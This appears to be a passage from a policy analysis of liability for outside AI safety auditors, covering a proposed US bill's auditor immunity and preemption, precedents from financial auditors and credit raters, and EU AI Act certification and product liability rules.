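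| What the IVO loses in a catastrophe | Yearly value to the IVO of thorough testing |
|---|---|
| The licence ($30m) | $300,000 |
| The licence and its own assets ($20m) | $500,000 |
| The licence, its own assets and $100m of cover from an insurer that charges careful firms less | $1.5m |

With immunity, the IVO saves only $300,000 by spending $1 million, so it has no financial reason to do the testing. But ending the immunity wouldn't be enough by itself, because the IVO has so little to lose compared with the damage. Liability would change its decision only if insurance were compulsory and the insurer could tell careful IVOs from careless ones.

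The threat of losing the licence works better if Commerce checks an IVO's work before a catastrophe. The bill lets Commerce order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. In this example, thorough testing is worth its cost if it reduces the yearly chance of losing the licence by about 3.3 percentage points. Frequent repeat assessments could make the difference that large, but lawsuits can't, because there is nothing to sue over until someone has been hurt.

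Much would therefore depend on how often Commerce checks the IVOs and whether it is willing to revoke a licence. If only three firms have licences and each works for two or three developers, revoking one would leave several of the largest developers without an assessor. Commerce might then tolerate a mediocre IVO for lack of a replacement. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report yearly on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are.

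### Could injured people still sue the developer?

The developer would usually be the main source of compensation, so the IVO's immunity would matter far more if the bill also blocked suits against developers. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law, regulation, order "or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption.

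The bill would almost certainly override the audit duty in Illinois. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York. Its effect on negligence suits is less clear, because they rest on duties that judges have developed over centuries rather than on an AI law. A court might still treat a jury's verdict as one of the requirements the bill forbids.

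The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law after one of its balloon catheters burst in his artery during heart surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after a detailed safety review, and federal law barred states from imposing any requirement on such a device that was "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court decided 8–1 that duties under negligence and product liability law count as requirements, because a verdict against the manufacturer would in effect require a safer catheter than the one the agency had approved. The Riegels lost those claims, but the decision left room for suits over violations of the federal rules.

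Most negligence suits against AI developers would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. The device law covered every state requirement related to safety or effectiveness, while section 9 covers only disclosure, auditing and reporting. A claim that a developer carelessly trained a model to attack hospitals, or released it without adequate safeguards, falls outside those areas, and the ordinary duty of care it relies on isn't "new".

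Section 9 also preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. A similar argument failed in *Riegel*, but it relied on an agency regulation that the Court found didn't help the plaintiffs. Here the statute itself would protect generally applicable laws.

The federal role is different too. The agency had approved the catheter's design, and the manufacturer couldn't make changes affecting its safety without permission. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private firm decides whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The government doesn't approve models before release, and the developer can add safeguards at any time. A jury that found the developer should have added another safeguard therefore wouldn't be contradicting a federal decision in the same way.

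Some claims are at more risk, such as a claim that the developer should have warned the public about a dangerous ability, or that a careful company would have hired a second outside tester. The developer would reply that a verdict on either ground creates a new obligation to disclose or be audited. It might also argue that a jury can't call a model unreasonably dangerous after a licensed IVO has found its risk acceptable, because that would obstruct the federal scheme. Courts sometimes accept such arguments even if the statute doesn't mention lawsuits. A clause like section 30 of the Illinois Act, which preserves existing claims, would remove most of this doubt.

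The bill doesn't give developers a compliance defence, so a favourable IVO report would be ordinary evidence of care, as in Illinois. But section 9 blocks states only from imposing new obligations, so a state could still pass a law like SB 3444, which would have reduced developers' liability.

Even if the claim against the developer survives, the IVO's immunity could reduce what the victim collects. In some states each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame, and a jury may assign a share to someone the plaintiff can't sue. If the jury in the hospital case found the developer 80% responsible and the IVO 20%, the hospital chain in such a state might collect $1.2 billion of its $1.5 billion loss. In a state that made the developer pay for the whole loss, the developer, rather than the hospital chain, would bear the IVO's $300 million share.

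### The arguments over immunity

The best argument for immunity is that few firms would take the job without it. An IVO might earn a few million dollars a year from a developer whose model could cause billions in damage. After a disaster, plaintiffs would sue everyone connected with the model, and even a firm that had done excellent work could go bankrupt defending itself. Careful firms might stay away, leaving the work to firms with little to lose. The developer also controls the model and usually has far more money, so it makes sense for the developer to bear most of the liability.

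This is a good reason to limit an IVO's liability, but a weak one for removing nearly all of it. Congress could cap damages at the amount of insurance an IVO can realistically buy, or protect only IVOs that follow best practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends something close to the second option. Section 5(q) goes much further by protecting even an IVO that carelessly breaks the rules. It also creates part of the liability gap that the paper warns about. If the developer goes bankrupt after a catastrophe, or persuades a jury that it reasonably relied on the IVO, the victims may have nobody left to sue.

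The immunity also protects IVOs from the wrong lawsuits. If people are hurt in a catastrophe, section 5(q) protects an IVO that was too lenient. But an honest IVO has reason to fear that the developer will sue over a harsh report that delayed a product or scared off customers. Section 5(q) doesn't cover that suit, even if the report prevented a catastrophe, because the developer's loss didn't come from one.

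Supporters could answer that liability makes auditors defensive rather than careful, so injured people would gain little from being able to sue them. Whether it does is partly a question of fact, and financial auditors, who can be sued, provide some evidence.

In its statement, Fathom praised the bill for holding IVOs accountable but didn't mention their immunity. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial interest in the clause. But it has spent years promoting IVOs, and immunity would make it easier to find firms willing to become one.

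OpenAI supported the Illinois law as a step towards a national standard, and section 9 would replace the state rules with a national standard. The immunity clause should make IVOs cheaper and easier to hire, but it would leave OpenAI and other developers with nobody to share the damages after a disaster.

The bill's critics have mostly objected to the limits on state laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the earlier draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject any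 bill that stops states from going further than federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Trahan's rewrite and the White House Accord

Trahan has moved towards these critics. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she released an outline on 19 November under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Illinois could then keep its audit wherever it is stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

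For now, the only national commitment to outside audits is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord's measures include having internal and external auditors assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

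A developer that signed the Accord and then skipped the outside audit wouldn't owe a fine for breaking its promise. But an injured person could still show the promise to a jury as evidence that leading developers consider outside audits a sensible precaution. A voluntary accord can't take away anyone's right to sue, so auditors hired under it would have to protect themselves by negotiating indemnities or liability caps with the developers.

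## Financial auditors and credit raters: what liability did to the checkers

Lenders and investors have been suing financial auditors for about a century, and in 2010 Congress made credit-rating agencies easier to sue. Both are in much the same position as an AI auditor, because the company they examine usually chooses and pays them, while outsiders lose money if they miss something. Their record is some evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes checkers more careful.

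### Who can sue a careless auditor

In February 1924, the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of $1.07 million, but the importer was insolvent. One of its employees had entered $706,843 of fake sales in the ledger, and the auditors apparently never compared the entry with the company's other records. The seventeen invoices supporting the entry had no shipping numbers or customer order numbers. The auditors had also found errors of $303,863 in an inventory totalling $347,219, but they corrected the figure and continued the audit.

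The auditors gave Stern 32 certified copies of the balance sheet, knowing that it would show them to lenders. Ultramares, which had done little business with Stern before, relied on one copy when it lent Stern money, and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the auditors' carelessness.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court accepted that the jury could find the audit careless but still overturned the award. Chief Judge Cardozo wrote that if auditors owed a duty of care to everyone who might read a certificate, one blunder could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He doubted that a businessman who received a certificate free, as one of many possible investors, would expect that much protection. The same rule would cover lawyers who vouch for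 bonds and companies that insure land titles, and he thought the legislature should decide on a change that large.

Cardozo left two exceptions. The first was for a certificate made out for a particular person's use. In an earlier case, a buyer of beans recovered what he had overpaid because public weighers had overstated the weight on a certificate made out for him. The second was fraud. An auditor who certifies a fact as true to its own knowledge, without having checked it, can be liable for deceit even if it believed the statement. The court ordered a new trial on that claim. An AI auditor that signed a statement that it had verified test results it never opened would run a similar risk with anyone who relied on the statement.

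The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a wider rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977). Under section 552, an auditor owes a duty of care to a limited group it knows will receive the report, in the kind of transaction it knows the report will influence, even if it doesn't know who the group's members are. If Stern had told its auditors that it wanted the certificate for a loan from a trade lender, Ultramares would have had a much better case. Most states now use something close to this rule, though New York keeps a narrower one. New Jersey's highest court went further in 1983 and let people sue if their reliance on the audit was reasonably foreseeable, but the legislature later cut that back.

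In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the purpose of the audit. The audited company was Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer whose share price had fallen from 143p to 63p in three months. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity and then took over the whole company. It later sued the auditors, Touche Ross, claiming that the audited profit of about £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000.

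The House of Lords assumed for the sake of argument that the facts Caparo alleged were true. It still held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because Parliament required the audit to help shareholders use their collective rights at the company's general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. This applied even to the shares Caparo bought after it had become a shareholder, and even if the auditors could have foreseen a takeover bid.

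The purpose test could help people injured by AI systems more than it helped Caparo, since the main purpose of an AI safety audit is to protect the public. But those injured would still have to show that the careless audit caused their injury. Ultramares and Caparo had read the accounts and acted on them, whereas a bystander has usually not heard of the audit report.

### The auditor as an insurer

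An audit gives investors information about a company, and it may also give them someone to sue. Accounting researchers call the second idea the insurance hypothesis. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and its accounts have a 5% chance of hiding a $40 million loss. If investors expect to recover a quarter of any such loss from the auditor, their claim is worth $500,000, or 0.5% of the company's value. They pay for it indirectly through the audit fee.

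An accounting firm's bankruptcy makes it possible to test this, because its past reports are as informative as before but nobody can collect much from it. Laventhol and Horwath, then the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, declared bankruptcy in November 1990. *The Insurance Hypothesis and Market Prices* (Menon and Williams, 1994) compared the change in its clients' share prices around the announcement with the market's. The clients' shares fell relative to the market, and they fell further at companies that had recently gone public.

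That pattern fits the insurance hypothesis because buyers of new shares have the strongest claim against an auditor. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably, so the buyers don't have to prove that it was careless.

But investors may have taken the bankruptcy as a sign that the firm's audits were bad, or worried about the cost of hiring a new auditor. The firm blamed the bankruptcy on its image as a "deep pocket", a defendant worth suing for its money. *Was audit quality of Laventhol and Horwath poor?* compares its audits with those of other firms and finds no sign that they were worse. This makes the first explanation less likely, although investors in 1990 didn't have those results.

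Another test involved a threat to KPMG that had nothing to do with its auditing. Between 2002 and 2005, the firm seemed at risk of criminal charges from the Justice Department for selling tax shelters, and charges could have destroyed it. *The Insurance Hypothesis* (2013) reports that KPMG's audit clients lost value when charges seemed more likely and gained value when news of a settlement came out. The effect seemed to come from clients that were in financial distress or likely to be sued, whose investors had the most use for a solvent auditor.

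Huang (2014) and a co-author found large losses among the clients of every audit firm when news of the KPMG grand jury broke. They attributed the losses to fear that the audit market would become even more concentrated, so some of the losses at KPMG's own clients may have had the same cause.

The evidence from other scandals is weaker. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002) reports that 284 clients of Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron, lost 2% of their value, or $37.1 million, in the three days after Andersen announced that it had shredded audit documents. Clients of its Houston office lost 4%. But a loss of trust in Andersen's work would also produce such a fall, and Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) attribute much of it to unrelated bad news for the industries in which Andersen had many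 clients. Pacini and Hillison, in *Client-firm market reaction to regulatory action against a major accounting firm*, found only limited evidence of a fall when California considered revoking Ernst & Young's licence.

Audits probably work partly as insurance, but nobody knows how much that insurance is worth. It also covers only people whom the law allows to sue the auditor. Shareholders had such claims against Laventhol, for example. A bystander to whom the auditor owes no duty is not covered, however much money the auditor has.

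### When meeting the standard is enough

If an auditor can escape liability by meeting a professional standard, it has little reason to do more than the standard requires. Dye (1993) built an economic model of this problem in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*. In the model, an auditor pays damages only if its work was substandard, and it can't pay more than it owns. The audit fee covers both the information in the audit and the value of a possible claim on the auditor's wealth.

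A simplified example shows how the standard and the auditor's wealth interact. An auditor chooses among four levels of work for a client whose accounts may hide a problem that would cost investors $200 million.

| Audit | Cost to the auditor | Chance that investors lose $200m | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $1m | 6% | $13m |
| Moderate | $2m | 4% | $10m |
| Thorough | $4m | 2% | $8m |
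| Exhaustive | $5m | 1% | $7m |

The exhaustive audit is best for everyone taken together. The next table shows which audit each firm would choose if it considered only its own costs, assuming courts can always tell which level of work the firm did.

| Auditor's wealth | Liable for every failure | Not liable if the audit was thorough | Not liable only if the audit was exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
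| $200m | Exhaustive | Thorough | Exhaustive |
| $60m | Moderate | Thorough | Moderate |
| $20m | Light | Light | Light |

The richest audit firm would do an exhaustive audit if it had to pay for every failure. But if the standard lets it avoid liability with a thorough audit, the firm does no more than that.

For the $60 million firm, the same protection raises effort. Its wealth limits what it can lose, so if it were liable for every failure, it would do only a moderate audit, at a total expected cost of $4.4 million. A thorough audit costs $4 million and removes the liability, so the firm chooses that instead. If regulators then raise the standard to exhaustive, complying costs $5 million, so the firm goes back to a moderate audit. The stricter standard doubles the risk to investors in this firm's clients, from 2% to 4%. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality*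 derives a similar result from differences in skill, where stricter standards lead some of the less skilled auditors to do worse audits.

The poorest firm does a light audit under any rule. The other two would do the same if they had complete immunity, unless something other than lawsuits made them do more. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs such immunity for carelessness in a catastrophe.

The example is a reasonable argument for the limited protection that Brundage and colleagues favour for auditors who follow best practice. But that protection depends on a clear standard, which AI auditing doesn't have yet. An auditor that can't predict what standard a court will apply may do extra work to be safe, or it may decide it can't count on the protection and do less.

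An auditor can also choose how much wealth to expose to claims. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicts that once the law lets auditors form limited companies, the wealthiest ones will do so and take money out of the companies so that claims can't reach it. The $200 million firm in the table could become a $60 million firm this way. Requiring auditors to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance would limit this.

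### A smaller share of the blame, and inspectors

When a company collapses after a fraud, its auditor is often the only defendant that can still pay. Before the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, any defendant that lost a federal securities-fraud suit could owe the whole loss. The Act kept that rule for defendants who knowingly broke the law, but others, including auditors who were merely reckless, generally pay only for their own share of the responsibility (proportionate liability).

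Suppose investors lose $100 million, a jury finds the company 90% responsible and the auditor 10%, and the company is bankrupt. Under the old rule, the auditor owed all $100 million. Under the new one, it owes $10 million, plus up to half as much again because the company can't pay its part. Investors therefore bear at least $85 million. (The Act makes an exception for people of modest means who lose a large part of what they own, and they can still collect in full from the auditor.)

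The reform moved losses from auditors to investors, and it may also have made auditors less careful. Lee and Mande (2003) looked at accruals, the estimates that managers can stretch to make profits look better. After 1995, clients of the biggest audit firms made more use of accruals that inflate profits, while clients of smaller firms didn't. This is consistent with the big firms becoming less careful, since they had the most to lose under the old rule. But the law changed for everyone at once, early in a stock market boom that also gave managers reasons to exaggerate profits.

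After Andersen collapsed in 2002, Congress relied on inspection rather than restoring the old liability. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets audit standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine or bar auditors. Most of the board's money comes from a fee on listed companies. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers without waiting for a client to fail. They keep criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year, then publish them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems.

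Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, so researchers could compare auditors that faced inspection with auditors that didn't. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The evidence for inspection is somewhat better than the evidence for lawsuits because it includes a comparison group from the same period.

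Reputation can also discipline auditors where shareholders can hardly sue them. German law has long substantially protected auditors from such suits. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) studied KPMG's German firm after a fraud at its client ComROAD and found that more clients than usual left KPMG that year, mostly small companies that had recently gone public.

Japanese regulators suspended the audit firm ChuoAoyama for two months in 2006 over its part in a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of its clients left (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012, *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*). Large companies and those with more room to grow were the most likely to leave, probably because they most needed investors to trust their accounts.

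### How the credit raters escaped liability

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three big agencies (Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch) gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Investors who sued them faced two main obstacles. The agencies argued that ratings were opinions, protected like a newspaper's editorials. They were also exempt from section 11, the law that makes auditors prove they investigated reasonably.

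A company that quotes an expert in the official document for a public offering has to file the expert's written consent, and by consenting the expert accepts liability under Section 11. Since the early 1980s, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule had let companies quote credit ratings without consent, so the raters took on no such liability.

Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010, cancelled the exemption because Congress wanted raters to face the same liability as other experts. All three big agencies responded by refusing their consent.

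Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of the offering document, and investors could look it up elsewhere. But SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of car loans or other debts, to disclose the rating in that document if the sale depended on it. They couldn't include it without the rating agency's consent, so new public offerings of these securities came to a halt.

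The SEC's staff gave way almost immediately. On 22 July, they told Ford Motor Credit, which raises money for car loans this way, that they wouldn't recommend action against it for leaving out the ratings. The concession was meant to last six months, but the staff extended it indefinitely in November. Section 939G remained law, but the raters avoided the liability by withholding consent and went on selling ratings. Investors could still rely on a rating when buying bonds, but they had no section 11 claim against the rater.

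The raters won because investors needed ratings and no other agency was ready to replace all three. The harm from a frozen market was immediate and visible, while any benefit from more careful ratings would have come slowly. The SEC had little time to find new raters or work out a limit on damages, because the exemption ended as soon as the Act became law.

Other parts of Dodd-Frank did take effect, making it easier to get a suit against a rater past its early stages and giving the SEC a new office to examine the agencies. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act to see whether the added pressure had made the ratings more accurate.

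The three economists found no sign that the Act had made credit ratings more accurate. Ratings were lower after the Act, and the raters gave more false warnings, meaning poor grades for bonds that didn't default within a year. Downgrades also moved prices less than before, which suggests they gave investors less information. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which the economists attribute to Moody's and Standard & Poor's having more reputation to protect there.

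A rater can become more cautious without becoming more accurate. Suppose it gives poor grades to 100 bonds and ten of them default. If it had given poor grades to 150 bonds and the same ten had defaulted, it would have issued 140 false warnings instead of 90 without catching any more defaults.

Counting a warning as false whenever the bond doesn't default within a year is harsh, though, because most bonds with a poor grade don't default that soon even when the grade is right. Any general lowering of grades will therefore produce more "false" warnings. The weaker price reaction to downgrades is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that definition. The study also can't isolate the effect of lawsuits, since the raters had escaped liability under section 11 and faced new regulation and public anger at the same time. It covers ordinary corporate bonds, while the worst failures before 2008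 were in mortgage securities.

deHaan (2017), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, came to a more favourable view. He found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though investors relied on them less. He was studying the crisis as a whole rather than the Act, so the two results can both be right, but his makes it harder to claim that pressure on the raters simply made ratings worse.

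### Applying this to a handful of AI auditors

AI auditors could refuse liability as the raters did, since developers will have few auditors to choose from. Their bargaining power would depend on what happens to a developer without an audit. In Illinois, the developer would face a fine but could keep its models running. If a law required a passed audit before a model's release, three or four auditors who all refused liability could block releases across the industry, and the government would be under pressure to exempt them from it. Legislators could reduce that pressure by arranging insurance and a cap on damages before the requirement takes effect, or by having government testers ready to do the audits.

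Liability might also affect an AI auditor's reports differently from a rater's grades. A rater has to pick a grade, so it can most easily protect itself by picking a lower one. An AI auditor can instead test less and claim less, for instance by reporting only that it found no evidence of one danger in three weeks of testing. Extra warnings might be worth having, because an unnecessary safeguard can do far less harm than a catastrophe, but narrower reports would leave both the developer and the public knowing less.

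AI audits probably won't offer the insurance value that investors saw in Laventhol unless the law requires AI auditors to be insured, because specialist testing groups have little money to pay claims. Big accounting firms have more and may enter the market, but they would have good reason to put the work in a separate company with few assets.

Reputation will probably also put less pressure on AI safety auditors than on financial auditors. ChuoAoyama's clients could move to other audit firms, and they wanted to because their shareholders cared about honest accounts. An AI developer may have no other auditor to switch to, and most of the people endangered by a bad safety audit are not its shareholders. Deployers could supply some of the missing pressure by refusing to buy models from a developer whose auditor has been discredited.

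The reasons for leaving the loss with investors don't apply well to bystanders. A lender can ask for more evidence, pay for its own investigation, charge a higher interest rate or spread its money over many borrowers. Someone in a hospital that an AI system attacks can't do any of this. But the fear of unlimited liability applies fully to AI audits, since a catastrophe could injure far more people than any auditor could compensate.

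American law is also more willing to compensate physical harm than lost money. Cardozo distinguished careless words from dangerous physical forces, which people must control once they set them in motion. Under section 324A of the *Restatement*, someone who takes on a safety task for another company can owe a duty of care to outsiders who suffer physical harm, for example if the company relied on the work. An AI auditor might owe this duty if a developer released a model because the auditor had approved its safeguards. No court has yet applied the section to an AI audit, but European courts have had to decide what the certifiers of medical devices owe to patients.

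## The European Union: certification, product liability and the breast implant case

For decades the European Union has required companies to have risky products checked before selling them. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends that system to AI, and a separate law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. The certification system failed badly in the 2000s, when a French company sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone. The company went bankrupt, so thousands of women sued the private firm that had certified it.

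### Acceptable residual risk under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's safety duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. They also include AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring and the safety of gas and electricity supplies. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has someone develop it) and sells it under its own name. The provider may have built the system on a model that another company trained.

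*Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

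Article 9 is stricter in some ways than the American laws. A model could pass the FRONTIER Act's test without a cheap safeguard that would make it much safer, but Article 9 would probably require the provider to adopt that safeguard if it were a feasible design change. Article 9 also has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so the gas explosion that injured one passer-by would count.

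But Article 9 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who decides, and for most systems the provider will decide. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a paper on the Act's idea of proportionate safeguards, concludes that these safeguards need further official guidance to stay effective as the technology changes. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider could argue that a danger it can't reduce falls outside the assessment, however large.

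Under *Article 13*, the provider must give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may be dangerous, and the human oversight it needs. If the supplier of the gas company's assistant knows that the assistant sometimes ignores repair warnings, it must tell the gas company, which can then reduce the risk by having a person confirm each command.

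The same warning can also shift the risk to the deployer. Deployers must follow the instructions, so if the gas company leaves the assistant unsupervised, the supplier can blame the gas company for the explosion. A supplier would save money by writing a warning instead of fixing the fault. Article 9 is meant to prevent this by putting safer design before warnings, but in most cases nobody outside the supplier checks whether a better design was feasible.

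### Who checks what, and from when

*Article 43* sets out who must assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale. The table's dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates for the most capable general-purpose models were already in the Act, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

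| Type of AI | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | The provider, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
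| The most capable general-purpose models | The developer, plus outside evaluators if it follows the code of practice | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

A notified body is a certifier, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to assess certain products. The provider chooses which one to hire, except that a public regulator assesses biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and bars them from consultancy work that could compromise their judgement.

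Under *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and later monitors the quality system. It can demand access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. So the assessment relies heavily on documents, although the notified body can also run tests.

The gas company's assistant would get no outside assessment. It probably counts as high-risk, because a malfunction endangers people, but gas supply is one of the Annex III uses that providers assess themselves. The Commission can extend outside assessment to those uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

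The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The EU delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Certifiers that already assess regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

A system already on sale when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the supplier launches the assistant in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies without assessing them. A supplier might therefore put off a safety improvement that would count as a significant change. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

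The most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, large-scale dangers particular to such models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

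The safety chapter requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess their models. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, as could happen in a shortage. Where the requirement applies, evaluators get access to the model's internal workings and to versions with few safeguards, which is more useful for finding dangerous abilities than a review of documents.

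Signing the code also has less legal effect than some accounts suggest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume they comply with the Act. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice don't grant one. Even if they did, the presumption would concern the developer's dealings with regulators and wouldn't decide a claim by someone the model had injured.

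### Liability without fault for software

Injury claims come under another law, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer has to compensate people injured by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. This largely settles for the EU whether a chatbot is a product, a question American courts are still considering. Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

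A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In the gas case, the injured woman would have to show that an assistant which reopens a valve during repairs is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. She wouldn't need to prove that a careful supplier would have run a better test. She could claim against the assistant's supplier and, if the defect was in the underlying model, against the company that trained it, since makers of defective components are also liable. Either could have to pay her whole loss and then try to recover a share from the other.

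If she can show that her claim is plausible, the court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, which would include records of a safety assessment. The next table shows how those records can affect the claim.

| What the evidence shows | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The court presumes that it was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise |
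| The manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The court presumes that it was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise |
| The product passed its assessment but was unsafe | The manufacturer is still liable |
| A legal requirement itself caused the defect | The manufacturer isn't liable |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect, given all the scientific and technical knowledge available | The manufacturer isn't liable, except where a member state has removed this defence |

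A failed assessment can greatly help a woman suing the supplier. If the product passed, the supplier can cite the assessment as evidence of safety, but passing is not a defence, and the court can still find the product defective. A supplier that followed an optional technical standard can't argue that a legal requirement caused the defect, because it could have chosen a safer design.

This is the case in the opening arithmetic where an audit lowers the risk without reducing the developer's share of the loss. Liability without fault also gives a company less reason to prefer a shallow audit. Unlike the developer in the Illinois example, it may have to pay whether or not an auditor has recorded a warning, so it benefits more from finding a defect early. It still has some reason to avoid creating evidence that it broke a safety rule, since that evidence triggers the presumption.

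The defence for undiscoverable defects may matter a lot for AI, because developers often can't explain why a model failed. But the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on what the company knew, so it would fail if an audit had found the defect and the company ignored the finding.

Manufacturers can't use contracts to limit or exclude what they owe an injured person. National law can't cap it either, so Germany has to drop its limit of €85 million for injuries caused by one product or defect. The gas company's failure to supervise the assistant wouldn't reduce what the supplier owes the woman. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make a defective product safe. Companies can still use contracts to decide which of them finally pays.

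Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital chain in the earlier example couldn't use it to recover the damage to its property. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. Losing money isn't enough on its own, so the bystander whose bank account was emptied would probably have no claim. Discrimination, the main danger from hiring and credit-scoring systems, isn't enough on its own either.

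### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. They can change little in it except the defence for undiscoverable defects. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

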